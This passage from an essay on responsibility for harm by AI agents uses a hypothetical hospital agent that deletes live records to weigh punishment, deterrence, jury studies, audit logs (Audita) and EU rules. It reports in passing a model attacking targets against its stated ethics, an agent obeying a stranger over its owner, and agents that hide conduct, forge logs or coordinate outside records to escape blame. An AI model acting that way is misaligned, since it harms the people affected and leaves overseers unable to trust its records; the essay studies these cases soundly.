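The agent's account can therefore be useful even if the agent cannot answer for anything. The agent can act as a witness, whose account only has to be reliable, or at least possible to check, while somebody else does the answering. Most work on reason-giving AI fits this role better than it fits the role of answering for what was done. Baum and colleagues want Herbert to make the hiring decision, and note that access to the software's reasons lets him be answerable for it, because he can cite the reasons he thought justified it.

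Their example depends on Herbert reading the software's reasons before he decides, when he can still adopt or reject them. The IT manager reads the agent's reasons only after the patient has died. They can help him explain the deletion to the family, but they cannot become his reasons for leaving the agent alone, because he did not have them then. To answer for that decision, he has to rely on what he knew that evening, such as the agent's record on earlier jobs and what the developer had told him.

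Someone also has to vouch for the agent as a witness. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that a person with a reputation for sound judgement has watched the machine over time and found it reliable, even without fully understanding how it works. Babushkina shows how such a record can mislead. She imagines someone deciding whether to take an animal home with only the verdict of a program that distinguishes dogs from wolves. The program has a high success rate, but it recognises wolves by the snow behind them, so the rate holds only for pictures like the ones it learned from. An agent's explanations could likewise be accurate about thousands of routine jobs, where people would have checked them, but inaccurate about a rare disaster.

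The developer's engineers can test the agent's explanation directly. They could restore a copy of the servers as they were that evening, rename the live records so that they match nothing, and run the agent again many times. If it still deletes the records, its explanation was wrong, even if it sounded candid. They could then mark the records as live in the manager's instruction and see whether that prevents the deletion. AISI's researchers changed the information Mythos 5 had about its target for much the same purpose, and learned more from the model's subsequent behaviour than from its earlier statements.

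The engineers could then give the family an explanation on their own authority, and would have to answer for it if they were wrong. They still could not explain why the developer sold an agent that could delete live records, or why the hospital let it work unsupervised. The agent's apology does not answer either question, so a hospital that forwarded it to the family as its reply would not have accounted for its own conduct at all.

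## Can an AI agent be blamed or punished?

If the family rejects the agent's apology, they may want something done to the agent. The hospital could shut the agent down or take away its permission to delete files, and the developer could retrain it. A court could seize any money the agent controlled. These measures all look a little like punishments, but whether any of them counts as punishment depends on what people want punishment to do.

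People impose sanctions for at least four purposes: to express blame, to give wrongdoers what they deserve, to deter wrongdoing, and to stop the same offender from doing it again. A prison sentence can serve all four, but each requires something different of the prisoner. Stopping repeat offenses requires very little, since confinement works on almost anyone. Deterrence works only on someone who can foresee the sentence and act to avoid it. Deserved punishment must be a hardship for the person who bears it, and communicating blame requires someone who can understand it.

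### The case against punishing an AI agent

The usual argument that nobody can punish an AI agent relies on the last two requirements.

1. To punish someone is to make them worse off because of a wrong they did, and to condemn them for it.
2. Nobody can make a thing worse off unless it has interests of its own.
3. Nobody can condemn an offender to any purpose unless the offender can grasp why the act was wrong.
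4. AI agents have no interests of their own and cannot grasp why an act was wrong.
5. So nobody can punish an AI agent.

Sparrow's claim that machines cannot suffer supports the part about interests. Having a goal does not seem to be enough to give an agent interests, because a chess program would then be worse off whenever it lost. It is unsettled whether any AI system has experiences that could give it interests, so this part of the fourth premise may turn out to be false. Even if it does, the hospital would not know how to punish its agent, because nobody can say whether retraining would hurt the agent, benefit it or replace it with a different one.

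The part about grasping wrongness has a parallel in criminal law. In *‘Hard AI Crime’*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) accept that an AI trading agent can intend to manipulate a market, in the sense that it selects manipulation as a means to profit. They argue that this is not enough for criminal responsibility, since infants can act intentionally too. An offender must also be able to respond to moral reasons, and they think AI agents respond only to self-interested ones. That is less obvious for language models, which can explain why market manipulation is wrong. But in tests, Claude Mythos 5 often attacked targets after stating elsewhere that such attacks would harm real people, so a model's ability to explain a moral reason is weak evidence that the reason affects what the model does.

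In a British case, a chatbot encouraged a crime but could not be guilty of it, because the law treats it as property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. A young man told his chatbot companion on the app Replika that he was an assassin, and it replied, "I'm impressed." Police later arrested him with a crossbow on his way to kill the Queen, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that a person who had written the same messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory. An English court once said that a husband who replies "oh goody" when someone announces a plan to kill his wife has given enough encouragement.

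Courts in Britain and America punish companies, which cannot feel anything either. But a company consists partly of people who lose money when it pays a fine, read the verdict and can change how the business runs. An AI agent has no such people inside it. The people around it, such as the hospital's managers, are separate from it, and a court can address them directly. Many legal theorists, especially in Germany, doubt that even a company can be a criminal.

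### What each measure would achieve

| | Express blame | Give what is deserved | Deter | Prevent repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Retraining** | To onlookers at most | Only if the change harms the agent | No, because it changes behaviour without any threat | Yes, if the new behaviour carries over to new situations |
| **Shutdown** | To onlookers | Only if the agent has an interest in continuing | Only if the agent takes the risk of shutdown into account | Yes for this agent, but not for others built on the same model |
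| **Loss of permissions** | Hardly, since it looks like maintenance | Only if the agent has an interest in its freedom | Only if the agent takes the loss into account | Yes, for any act that needs the permission |
| **Seizure of assets** | To onlookers | No, if the loss really falls on an owner | Yes, if the agent counts lost money as a cost | Only if the agent needs the money to act |

The measures are most effective at prevention, but that alone does not make them punishments. The hospital would have just as good a reason to revoke the agent's permissions if the deletion had been a blameless accident, just as it would withdraw a faulty drug pump.

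Some legal scholars have proposed penalties that more closely resemble human ones. Gabriel Hallevy suggests deletion instead of execution, and work for the public good instead of community service. Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, doubt that the public would accept these as punishments, since people may not regard deletion as a harm. They also ask what "the accused" would be when an AI system exists in several versions or runs in many places. Deleting the hospital's copy of the model would leave the same model running in other hospitals.

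Punishment can also be meant to influence people other than the one punished. As Ungless and colleagues report, Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch argued in 2019 that punishing an AI system could express condemnation of what it did and deter others from developing similar products. But they rejected the idea because its drawbacks were too great, and preferred naming a responsible person in advance. Neither benefit depends on any feature of the AI system, because a court could condemn the harm in a public judgment and fine the developer without treating the system as a criminal.

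### Deterring what nobody can blame

Nerantzi and Sartor think the search for someone to blame has distracted lawyers from deterrence. They concentrate on "hard AI crimes", in which an AI agent intentionally does something that would be a crime if a person did it, and no human is culpable. Their example is a trading agent that its owner told to maximise profit. Economists have long modelled criminals as weighing the gains of a crime against the expected penalty. An agent built to maximise a numerical measure of success is designed to make this calculation, which real criminals often fail to make.

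In the paper's worked example, honest trading is worth 2 units to the agent. Manipulation is worth 10 if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the owner's reputation. With a 20% chance of detection, manipulation has an expected value of 0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 10 = 9.6, so the agent manipulates. If the law adds a penalty of 100 units for being caught, detected manipulation is worth 8 − 100 = −92. The expected value of manipulation falls to 0.2 × (−92) + 0.8 × 10 = −10.4, and the agent trades honestly.

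Hegel objected that punishing people only to deter others treats them like dogs facing a raised stick. Nerantzi and Sartor answer that threatening an AI agent this way violates no moral rights, because it has none. They also accept that such a penalty burdens the agent but is not, strictly speaking, a punishment. So their proposal is compatible with the argument that nobody can punish an AI agent.

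A practical difficulty is that the model assumes the agent cannot influence its chance of being caught. If the agent could reduce that chance from 20% to below about 8%, manipulation would again be worthwhile despite the penalty. A capable agent would therefore have as much reason to hide its conduct as to improve it. Penalties meant to deter misconduct could then make the agent's account of its own reasons less trustworthy to investigators.

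Penalizing the trading agent also raises the question of fairness again. The agent considers only its user's gains and losses, so the penalty that deters it is a loss to the user. When deterrence fails, the user has to pay despite having, by definition, done nothing culpable. Charging users for the damage their agents do may be reasonable, but it is closer to a liability to compensate than to punishment.

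The proposal does not cover the hospital case, because the agent deleted the live records by mistake. A large penalty might still have led it to check the dates, if it was considering the chance of an error. The hospital could have prevented the deletion more simply by giving the agent no access to clinical records. Nerantzi and Sartor discuss agents built to obey rules outright, but prefer penalties, partly because the law sometimes allows people to break a contract and pay damages when that is more efficient. That reasoning does not suit medication records, which an agent should not delete however much the disk space is worth.

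### Arresting the software

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons. Leibo and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, would stop asking what an AI agent really is. They think a community can split the bundle, so that an AI agent might be open to sanctions without having a vote, or able to make contracts without anyone supposing that it is conscious.

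Leibo and colleagues' main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and is still running years after its owner died. If it then does harm, the victims have nobody to sue. Maritime law has long dealt with a similar problem. Because shipowners may live abroad or hide behind shell companies, a court can arrest the ship itself and sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software in the same way.

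Arresting a ship works because the ship is valuable, is in one place, and often has an owner who will come to court to get it back. An agent might have no savings, and its software can be copied. Leibo and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want each agent to have a stable identity, perhaps through registration, so that a court can find it. Even if that works, arrest is a way to get a debt paid. It does not give the victims anyone's reasons for what happened, and it is not understood as a punishment that the ship deserves.

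A pragmatist could reply that if sanctions on the agent get the claim paid and the danger removed, it makes no practical difference whether the agent is to blame. That is persuasive for the ownerless agent, where the alternative is no remedy at all, but much less so for the hospital case, where the developer and manager can be identified. Joanna Bryson and other critics of AI personhood warn that companies could use it to move responsibility onto a machine that nobody can usefully punish. In the hospital case, adding a defendant that has no money and no reasons to give would mainly benefit the developer.

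### The vulnerability gap

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, argue that the debate since Matthias has misidentified the responsibility gap. They call the usual worries about control and knowledge a "red herring", because people often lack both. Hunger, fatigue and hidden biases affect people's decisions without their noticing, and the reasons they give afterwards are often invented. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that researchers dispute how well some of these findings replicate. Still, people routinely hold one another responsible without anything like full self-knowledge.

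Vallor and Vierkant justify this by drawing on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer, who think that a main purpose of holding people responsible is to make them better at being responsible. On this view, acting responsibly is a skill like mountain biking, which people keep up through practice and feedback, and much of the feedback comes from other people's resentment, gratitude and hurt. The feedback can improve someone even if they could not have prevented the harm.

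Blame works only on someone it can affect. People who do harm risk guilt, shame and the loss of others' trust. Software does not, and large organisations often shield the people who build and run it from those it injures. Vallor and Vierkant call this asymmetry the vulnerability gap. Engineers can still make the software behave better, but that does not make it responsible, just as steering an asteroid away from the Earth would not make the asteroid responsible.

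Vallor and Vierkant support the claim with three versions of a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. In the first, a doctor makes the mistake and cannot explain why. She must still face the patient, whose distress may make her more careful. In the second, an AI system makes the diagnosis, and a medical professional who never meets patients checks samples of its output. The patient does not know who has to answer for the mistake, and the professional may not know either. In the third, a medic invented, built and deployed the system alone. The medic may have no better idea why the system went wrong, but clearly has to answer for it.

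The third version does not quite isolate vulnerability. The inventor chose the design, the tests and the patients, and so had far more control over the system than the professional who checked samples, though not over the particular diagnosis. That control may be why the inventor seems answerable. The examples are also better evidence about answerability than about accountability. On Duff's view, answerability can survive a loss of control, and Vallor and Vierkant say that the doctor must answer even if her error was blameless. But if the hospital wants to dismiss her, what she could control and know matters.

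The point about vulnerability holds despite these objections, and functional sanctions do not address it. An agent can factor a penalty into its calculations, but the family's grief cannot affect it as it might affect the IT manager. Simply having a person meet the family would not help, though. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk worker who faces stranded passengers after an automated system has rebooked them. Their anger can hurt the worker, who neither caused the problem nor can fix it, so the anger is unfair and nobody learns anything from it. A hospital would make the same mistake if it sent a receptionist to meet the family.

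Vallor and Vierkant concede that companies and bureaucracies created the same gap before AI did, and they leave the remedy to later work. Weir-McAndrew is looking for one in *The Vulnerability Gap*, a doctoral project that they supervise.

### What the public wants

Many people blame machines, even though philosophers may agree that doing so makes no sense. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) gave 3,315 Americans a story about an offence in medicine or war by a human, a robot or an AI program, then repeated the survey with a representative sample of 244. In the main survey, participants' average desire to punish, on a scale from 0 to 3, was 1.42 for the machines and 2.41 for the humans. They rated the machines' awareness of what they were doing at only 0.54.

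The same people did not expect the punishment to work. They doubted that punishing a machine would deter it (−0.75 on a scale from −2 to 2) or achieve retribution (−0.89). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96) or have physical independence (−0.55), which the law could then take away. They were mildly hopeful only that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55).

In Lima and colleagues' data, people who thought a machine could reform did not want to punish it any more than others did (a correlation of −0.02), whereas people who believed in deterrence or retribution wanted more punishment (0.34 and 0.28). These results count against their suggestion that people who ask for punishment may really want reform. An older experiment that Ungless and colleagues describe suggests that the impulse to punish can be strong even when punishment achieves nothing. People who discovered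 that a computer program had cheated them gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, though they later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested Sparrow's story of the bombed prisoners on 307 people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Some read about a human pilot and others about an AI pilot. The AI pilot's average rating for moral responsibility was above the midpoint of a seven-point scale in the United States and Germany and close to it in Japan, but lower than the human pilot's in all three countries. Participants held the commander more responsible for sending the AI pilot than for sending the human. The combined responsibility of pilot and commander was about the same in both cases, as if people had shifted part of the blame from the AI pilot to the commander.

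More recent studies use AI agents like today's. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants read about a user who asked an AI system to make money, which it did by hacking bank accounts. On average, they rated the system's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45. The story included only the system and the user, so participants could not blame the developer.

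Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, gave participants more choices of whom to blame. They taught 199 Americans the legal test for fault and asked them to act as jurors in two of four stories. The jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI system and the system itself. In one story, which was close to the hospital case, an AI system deleted business data from a shared server after the victim, who managed the server, had ignored two emails recommending backups. Across all the stories, 36% of participants gave the AI system some fault at least once. One juror assigned it 65% of the fault because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first."

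Nearly two thirds never blamed the AI system, which suggests that people are less inclined to blame AI when they have a legal test to apply and other parties to consider. Attributing a mind to AI does not by itself explain why the rest blamed it, since people who credited the AI systems they use every day with feelings or self-control were barely more likely to assign it fault.

Nguyen and colleagues then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the system, some of its share went to the victim or the user instead of the company. Everyone's share would rise if participants scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, but in 26 of 95 answers the victim or the user received more blame than this would explain. The sample is small, but it suggests that a jury that cannot blame the agent may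 blame the hospital's IT manager, who used it, more than it otherwise would.

### What victims' resentment is about

Ungless and colleagues fear a "satisfaction gap", in which the law punishes the wrong thing, or nothing, and victims stay angry. They cite the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims cannot simply choose to get satisfaction from someone other than the apparent cause of their suffering. Mulligan sees this as a reason to let people punish robots. However, participants in Lima's survey wanted machines punished but did not expect the punishment to achieve retribution, so the family might destroy the agent and feel no better.

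Rebera (2024), in *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents*, gives a different account of what victims lose. Resentment is one of the "reactive attitudes", the feelings people have in response to how others treat them. People keep or drop these feelings as they learn more about what someone did, why, and what sort of person they are. Rebera argues that this adjustment is an important part of how victims make sense of a harm. AI agents can disrupt it, and victims then suffer a second harm because they cannot understand what happened to them. He calls this a hermeneutic harm and thinks it can occur whether or not there is a responsibility gap.

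The patient's family might first resent the nurse who gave the wrong dose, then stop when they learn what the screen showed. They might next resent the IT manager, but less so if he had trusted a clear promise in the developer's manual. Each time, they would learn something about how much a person had cared about the patient. They could also find out which files the agent compared, but they would still have no way to tell whether it had been callous, careless or neither. They would have no answer that could confirm or ease their anger, and it would not be irrational for them to keep returning to it.

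If Rebera is right, punishing a substitute would not repair this harm, because the family would not learn from a fine why the patient died. An honest account from the people who chose and supervised the agent could do more. The family may discover that someone was indifferent to the risk and go on resenting that person with good reason, or learn that everyone took reasonable care and begin to let the resentment go.

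## Do logs make anyone answerable?

Even if the people who chose and supervised the agent give the family an account of the death, the family will want to know whether it is true. The agent's log, an automatic record of what the agent did, could help them find out. It can include the instructions people gave the agent, its permissions, its model version, each time it used another program (a "tool call"), the reasoning it wrote down as it worked, and any approvals it received from people. *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing* (2026), a research manifesto, calls for records that link all of this in a single chain, from a person's goal to the agent's final action.

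*Auditable Agents* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no agent system can be accountable unless investigators can reconstruct what it did from trustworthy evidence. It defines "accountability" as the ability to check whether a system followed the rules and to assign responsibility. The claim is too strong if accountability means being open to blame. Even if the agent kept no log, the family could fairly blame the IT manager for leaving it alone with hospital files and the developer for selling an agent that didn't keep one.

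### The hospital agent's log

These entries for the night of the deletion are invented, and a real log might have thousands more. The middle column may be wrong if someone has altered the log.

| Entry | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **18:02** Instruction from the IT manager's account: "Free 400 GB by morning." | Someone using that account gave the instruction, with no exception for clinical records. | Whether it was the manager, and why he thought it safe to go home |
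| **18:02** Run 7731 starts on model version 4.2. | Which version acted, so engineers know what to test | Why the developer thought that version was ready to sell |
| **18:03** Permission: read and delete on all servers. Granted in March by a shared administrator account. | The agent had permission to delete the records. | Who granted it, and whether they thought about clinical records |
| **18:03** Approval setting: duplicates need no confirmation (factory default). | The agent did not have to ask anyone before deleting duplicates. | Why the developer chose that default, and whether the hospital knew |
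| **20:47** Tool call: compare two folders. Result: 99.8% identical, dates differ. | The agent received the information about the dates. | Whether the dates had any effect on what it did next |
| **20:49** Stated reasoning: "The second folder is a duplicate. Removing it is the safest option." | The agent wrote this before the deletion, not after the death. | Whether this reasoning produced the deletion |
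| **20:49** Tool call: delete second folder. Result: success. | The agent deleted the live records at that time. | Why anyone thought it acceptable to let it |
| **21:10** Message to the manager: "412 GB freed." Not opened. | The agent reported finishing, and nobody read the report that night. | Whether the manager had a duty to check |

These entries can show that someone's account is false. If the manager told the family that he had ordered the agent to leave clinical records alone, the first entry would contradict that. If the developer claimed that the hospital had switched off a confirmation step, the fourth entry would show that the product came without one.

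But none of the log entries gives a person's justification for what they did. The manager never typed his reason for going home, and the developer's reason for the default setting would be in meeting minutes, if anyone recorded it. The agent's stated reasoning is the only entry that looks like a reason, and engineers would have to test whether it reflects how the agent actually made its decision.

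The log also doesn't show who owes the family an answer. The manager's account appears in two entries and the developer's staff appear in none, although they chose the setting that let the agent delete the folder without asking. Who must answer depends on who had a duty to protect the records. We determine this from contracts, laws and moral argument, and a log can only show whether someone carried out the duty.

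### Linking an act to a person

The hospital's log records accounts, which several people may share. Two other kinds of record can link an agent's act to a particular person. An agent identifier is a label that distinguishes one agent, or one run of it, from other copies of the same software. A delegation record is a signed statement that a named person authorized that agent to do certain things. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites Alan Chan and colleagues for identifiers and Tobin South and colleagues for delegation.

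The terms of the delegation affect who was at fault. If the manager had signed a record that let the agent delete temporary files until six in the morning, the deletion would have exceeded the agent's authority, and the developer would have to explain why that was possible. If he had signed for "any duplicates", the manager would have more to explain. Delegation records would also help when agents obey strangers. When Natalie persuaded Ash to reset the email of its owner, Chris, a record of what he had authorised would have shown that she had no authority over the agent.

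A signature shows who authorised an agent, but that person may have had little choice. For example, a hospital could require its most junior technician to sign every delegation. Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, describe a responsibility gap as a mismatch between the responsibility someone is assigned and the control they have. They want software designers to specify in advance where human judgement applies and how people can review or override the system's decisions. A technician who signed for an agent but had no way to stop it could use such a specification to show that the hospital had given them responsibility without control.

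### Audita: calculating who was at fault

Du and Chen designed Audita, a six-step system, to turn an agent's log into a finding about fault. It is for groups of robots directed by language models, where the robot's maker, the software supplier and the factory can all blame one another after an accident. Ordinary logs don't settle such disputes because they are meant for debugging and don't establish who wrote an entry or whether any entries are missing.

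1. **Record.** Every agent and human supervisor signs each message they send. The message lists the earlier messages it responds to and the effect it is meant to have. The system seals messages in batches with a cryptographic fingerprint, and several parties hold copies of it, so that nobody can secretly change an old entry.
2. **Define the harm.** The operator states the harm as a condition that the record can show to be true, such as a robot coming too close to a worker. Audita then collects the messages that led to it.
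3. **Discard commands that had no effect.** A dangerous command does not count as a cause if a safety lock blocked it.
4. **Grade the causes.** Audita looks for sets of actions that would have prevented the harm if nobody had taken them, leaving out any action the set does not need.
5. **Replay.** It reruns the events without the suspected cause and reports that cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set margin.
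6. **Apply duties.** It compares each party's conduct with a list of duties registered in advance. A party is culpable only if it both breached a duty and helped cause the harm.

In the simplest cases, a party's grade is 1 divided by the number of actions in the smallest set that includes one of its own. Suppose two agents had each sent a command that was enough by itself to delete the hospital's records. Stopping only one command would not have prevented the deletion, so the set has two members and each agent gets a grade of 1/2. In the actual hospital case, the deletion needed both the manager's instruction and the agent's command, so cancelling either would have prevented it and each party gets a grade of 1. The grades do not have to add up to 1, which avoids the completeness axiom that caused trouble for Tibebu and Shemtaga.

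Whether anyone in the hospital case is culpable depends on the list of duties. If the list requires the agent to compare dates, the agent is at fault. If it requires the manager to review deletions, Audita can count his failure to do so as a cause, and he is at fault. If it includes neither duty, nobody is at fault. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that a verdict must always state the standard it applies. The people who write the list therefore make much of the moral judgement, and the family could ask them to justify it. A finding that the agent is culpable would also leave Sparrow's problem unsolved, because nobody can punish the agent.

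### What the tests measured

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. Three models solved each problem and a fourth combined their answers. The researchers introduced faults, and in 138 of 145 failures a solver and the combining model were jointly responsible, so a method that names a single culprit would have missed one of them. The researchers measured error as the distance between the grades a method reported and the correct grades. A language model that read the log and named a culprit had an error of 0.589, and the version of Audita designed for practical use had an error of 0.159.

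Audita was also tested on more than 1,000 simulated incidents, based partly on 42 public records of robot accidents, and made no errors in the main tests. In 300 simulated accidents that nobody had caused, it blamed nobody. The language model, Qwen2.5-72B, blamed someone every time, even though its instructions allowed it to answer "none". Today's best models are well ahead of Qwen2.5-72B and may do better. Still, a hospital that asks a chatbot to work out from its logs who caused an accident is likely to get a name, even if nobody caused it.

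The "correct" grades came from the same definition of responsibility that Audita uses, so the perfect score shows that Audita applies this definition accurately, but not that it identifies the people who deserve blame. Audita's accuracy also depends heavily on replay. On 184 existing logs that nobody could rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for the language model, depending on the method. Exact replay requires fixed model weights and settings, which a hospital that rents its model from another company would probably lack. The hospital would have to repeat the run many times and estimate the risk.

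Audita's clearest advantage is that it resists tampering. When the researchers forged entries in an unsigned copy of the record, an innocent party took the blame in all 450 trials. The same forgeries had no effect on the signed version. An agent with a valid signature could still arrange for an innocent party's action to cause the harm, and this worked in all 600 attempts. But Audita never found the innocent party culpable, because that party had breached no duty. This protection would matter to the IT manager if a supplier tried to shift the blame onto him.

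Du and Chen say that Audita targets two of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's four gaps, the culpability gap and the public accountability gap. They do not claim that it addresses the moral accountability gap, which is the closest of the four to answerability. Their claim about culpability also needs qualifying, because where everyone involved has a legitimate excuse, better evidence would only confirm those excuses. Audita can help when somebody was at fault but nobody can prove who, which may look like a culpability gap to outsiders.

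### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires systems it classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to spotting risks from the system or substantial changes to it, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring it in use (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 12 Record-Keeping*). None of these purposes concerns anyone's reasons for using the system.

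This duty does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems put on the market before the rules apply are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

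The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to a national authority. They must report as soon as they establish that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after learning of it, according to Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* (2024). Formally, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*. But the Omnibus postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the duty probably binds no one before December 2027.

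Providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" must separately report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission does not treat such a report as an admission of wrongdoing. This fits Duff's view that a person can owe an answer without being liable. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says the reporting duty for high-risk systems gives authorities early warning and establishes "clear accountability for providers". This is administrative accountability, in which the provider owes the report to the authority rather than to the victims.

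The Omnibus also lets the AI Office order some companies to provide access to their AI systems and explain them. This power covers companies whose systems run on a general-purpose model from their own corporate group, and AI in very large online platforms. Companies can be fined for giving incomplete or misleading information, as Cruise was in the United States for its incomplete reports.

The developer of the hospital's agent might not have to provide a log or a report under these rules. Managing disk space is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The other main way for AI to count as high-risk is as a "safety component" of a regulated product, and under the Omnibus, software meant only for automation or efficiency has no safety function. The definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, which describes this agent well. But the agent would still have to be part of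 a regulated product, such as a medical device, and a storage tool that the hospital bought separately probably is not.

### Logs that only the company can read

In *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2019) argues that people who use AI owe an explanation to those it affects. The usual argument for explainable AI is that users cannot act responsibly without knowing what they are doing. Coeckelbergh accepts this but, like Duff, also asks to whom people are responsible. His answer is the "responsibility patient", the person affected by an action, who can rightly ask why it happened. One of his examples is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, after which the manufacturer and the airline could not properly explain to grieving families what had happened.

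For Coeckelbergh, explainable software should help people answer other people. He assumes that only humans can be responsible, so the software's output matters only as material for their answers. He does not ask for a complete causal history, which people rarely expect from one another. Instead, the person explaining should choose what the listener needs to know, and the best way to find that out is to ask them.

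If only the developer can read the hospital agent's log, its engineers can use it to repair the product, which is the usual reason for wanting explainability. But the family would have to trust whatever the developer chose to tell them. The log might even leave them worse off, because the developer could quote the entries about the manager and leave out the one about its own default setting.

Giving the family the raw log would not help much. They probably could not interpret it, and it might contain other patients' records. Coeckelbergh allows others to demand an explanation on behalf of someone who cannot, which suggests having an independent investigator read the log and answer the family's questions. A developer could reasonably ask the investigator to keep trade secrets confidential, but it could not reasonably insist on being the log's only reader. Anthropic has given METR its transcripts,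 which shows that such access is possible.

Audita's sealed records would let such an investigator check that nobody had removed an entry, even if the contents were encrypted. Du and Chen picture the machine's maker, the software supplier, the factory, the insurer and the regulator all holding the fingerprint needed for this check. They do not mention the injured worker, but they could easily add a representative of the victims.

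Coeckelbergh moves between explanations and reasons and suggests that much the same holds for both. But even an investigator with full access to the log would have to ask the manager for his reason for leaving. The investigator could then use the log to test his answer, for example by checking how full the servers were when he gave the instruction.

### Fairer sanctions and misleading records

A log can also make a sanction fairer, because it can show whether the agent gave the manager any warning. A developer that deliberately keeps no log deprives the manager of that evidence and should have to answer for it.

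Logs can mislead even when every entry is true. A record that the manager approved a deletion does not show whether he thought about it for ten minutes or clicked through it with 200 other requests. An investigator who already knows about the death will immediately notice the line about the differing dates, which would have been much harder to spot among thousands of others that night. People and agents can also communicate outside the log. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination between agents out of the log, Audita could no longer detect part of the responsibility for the harm.

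An agent's log also records how people used the agent in much more detail than how others designed and bought it. The log shows when the manager gave his instruction and when he failed to open a message. The developer had decided months earlier that duplicates would need no confirmation, and the hospital's directors may have bought the agent so that they could employ fewer technicians. An inquiry that relies on the log alone will have a detailed record of what the manager did that evening but almost no evidence about either decision.

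## Can someone be answerable for harm that was not their fault?

An inquiry might look beyond the log, question everyone involved and conclude that they all took proper care, so nobody was at fault for the patient's death. Duff's driver whose steering failed was not at fault either, but still owed the owner of the damaged car an answer. Philosophers who want something similar for AI disagree about where the duty to answer comes from. Some think people can take it on by agreeing to it, while others think people can have it simply because they caused a harm they were supposed to guard against.

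### Accepting blame in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, accept Sparrow's argument that it is unfair to blame the programmers of a truly autonomous weapon and pointless to blame the weapon. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which someone of high rank, such as a general or a president, agrees beforehand to take the blame for whatever the weapons do. Anyone who wanted the office would have to agree to this, and the weapons should not be deployed if nobody is willing.

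Champagne and Tonkens compare this to the captain of a ship, who accepts blame for the officers' conduct as part of the job. They admit that people also blame scapegoats for harm they did not cause. But they think scapegoating is unfair because the group picks its victim arbitrarily, and that free and informed consent removes the unfairness. Before anyone switched on the agent in the hospital, a director might sign a form accepting the blame for anything it did.

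In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener objected to this proposal with two dilemmas, the first about fault. If the director took every reasonable care, she does not deserve blame, and signing a form cannot make her deserve it, just as people cannot make themselves deserve hatred by declaring that they do. If she was careless, she is already to blame and the form adds nothing. Kiener thinks the same is true of criminal punishment, because a conviction condemns the offender.

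Champagne and Tonkens could reply that the law sometimes convicts people without proof of fault, under strict liability. Kiener's second dilemma addresses this reply. Strict liability is mostly for minor offences that carry little stigma, unlike a massacre of prisoners. A commander's consent might make such a conviction fairer, but if she consents only once, when she takes up her post, she doesn't know what she will be convicted of. It would be fairer to ask for her consent repeatedly while she is in command, but then she could refuse, and there would still be nobody to hold responsible.

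The second dilemma is weaker than the first, because Champagne and Tonkens can make each deployment depend on a signature. If the commander refuses to sign, the weapon stays off and causes no harm for anyone to be responsible for. The first dilemma is harder to escape because they themselves say that punishment should "go only to those that deserve it", and a signature shows only that the commander agreed to be punished.

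Champagne and Tonkens (2023) replied to Kiener a decade after their first paper, in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*. They extend the blank check to all autonomous robots. Although the title refers to answerability, the proposal concerns accountability, because the person who signs is still open to blame and punishment. They argue that an "indirect" fault is enough if the person knowingly accepted it. On their account, nobody would have activated the robot without the signature, so the harm would not have happened.

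But many acts that are necessary for a harm are blameless. The patient would have lived if the nurse had not given the dose, but that does not put the nurse at fault. Switching on a dangerous and unpredictable machine can be reckless, but then the director is to blame for switching it on, whether or not she signed anything. Her signature would be useful evidence that she knew the risk. Having to sign might also make her ask harder questions first, which Champagne and Tonkens rightly count as an advantage. That is a good reason for a hospital to require signatures, but it does not show that a careful director who signs deserves blame for what happens next.

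### Taking on a duty to answer

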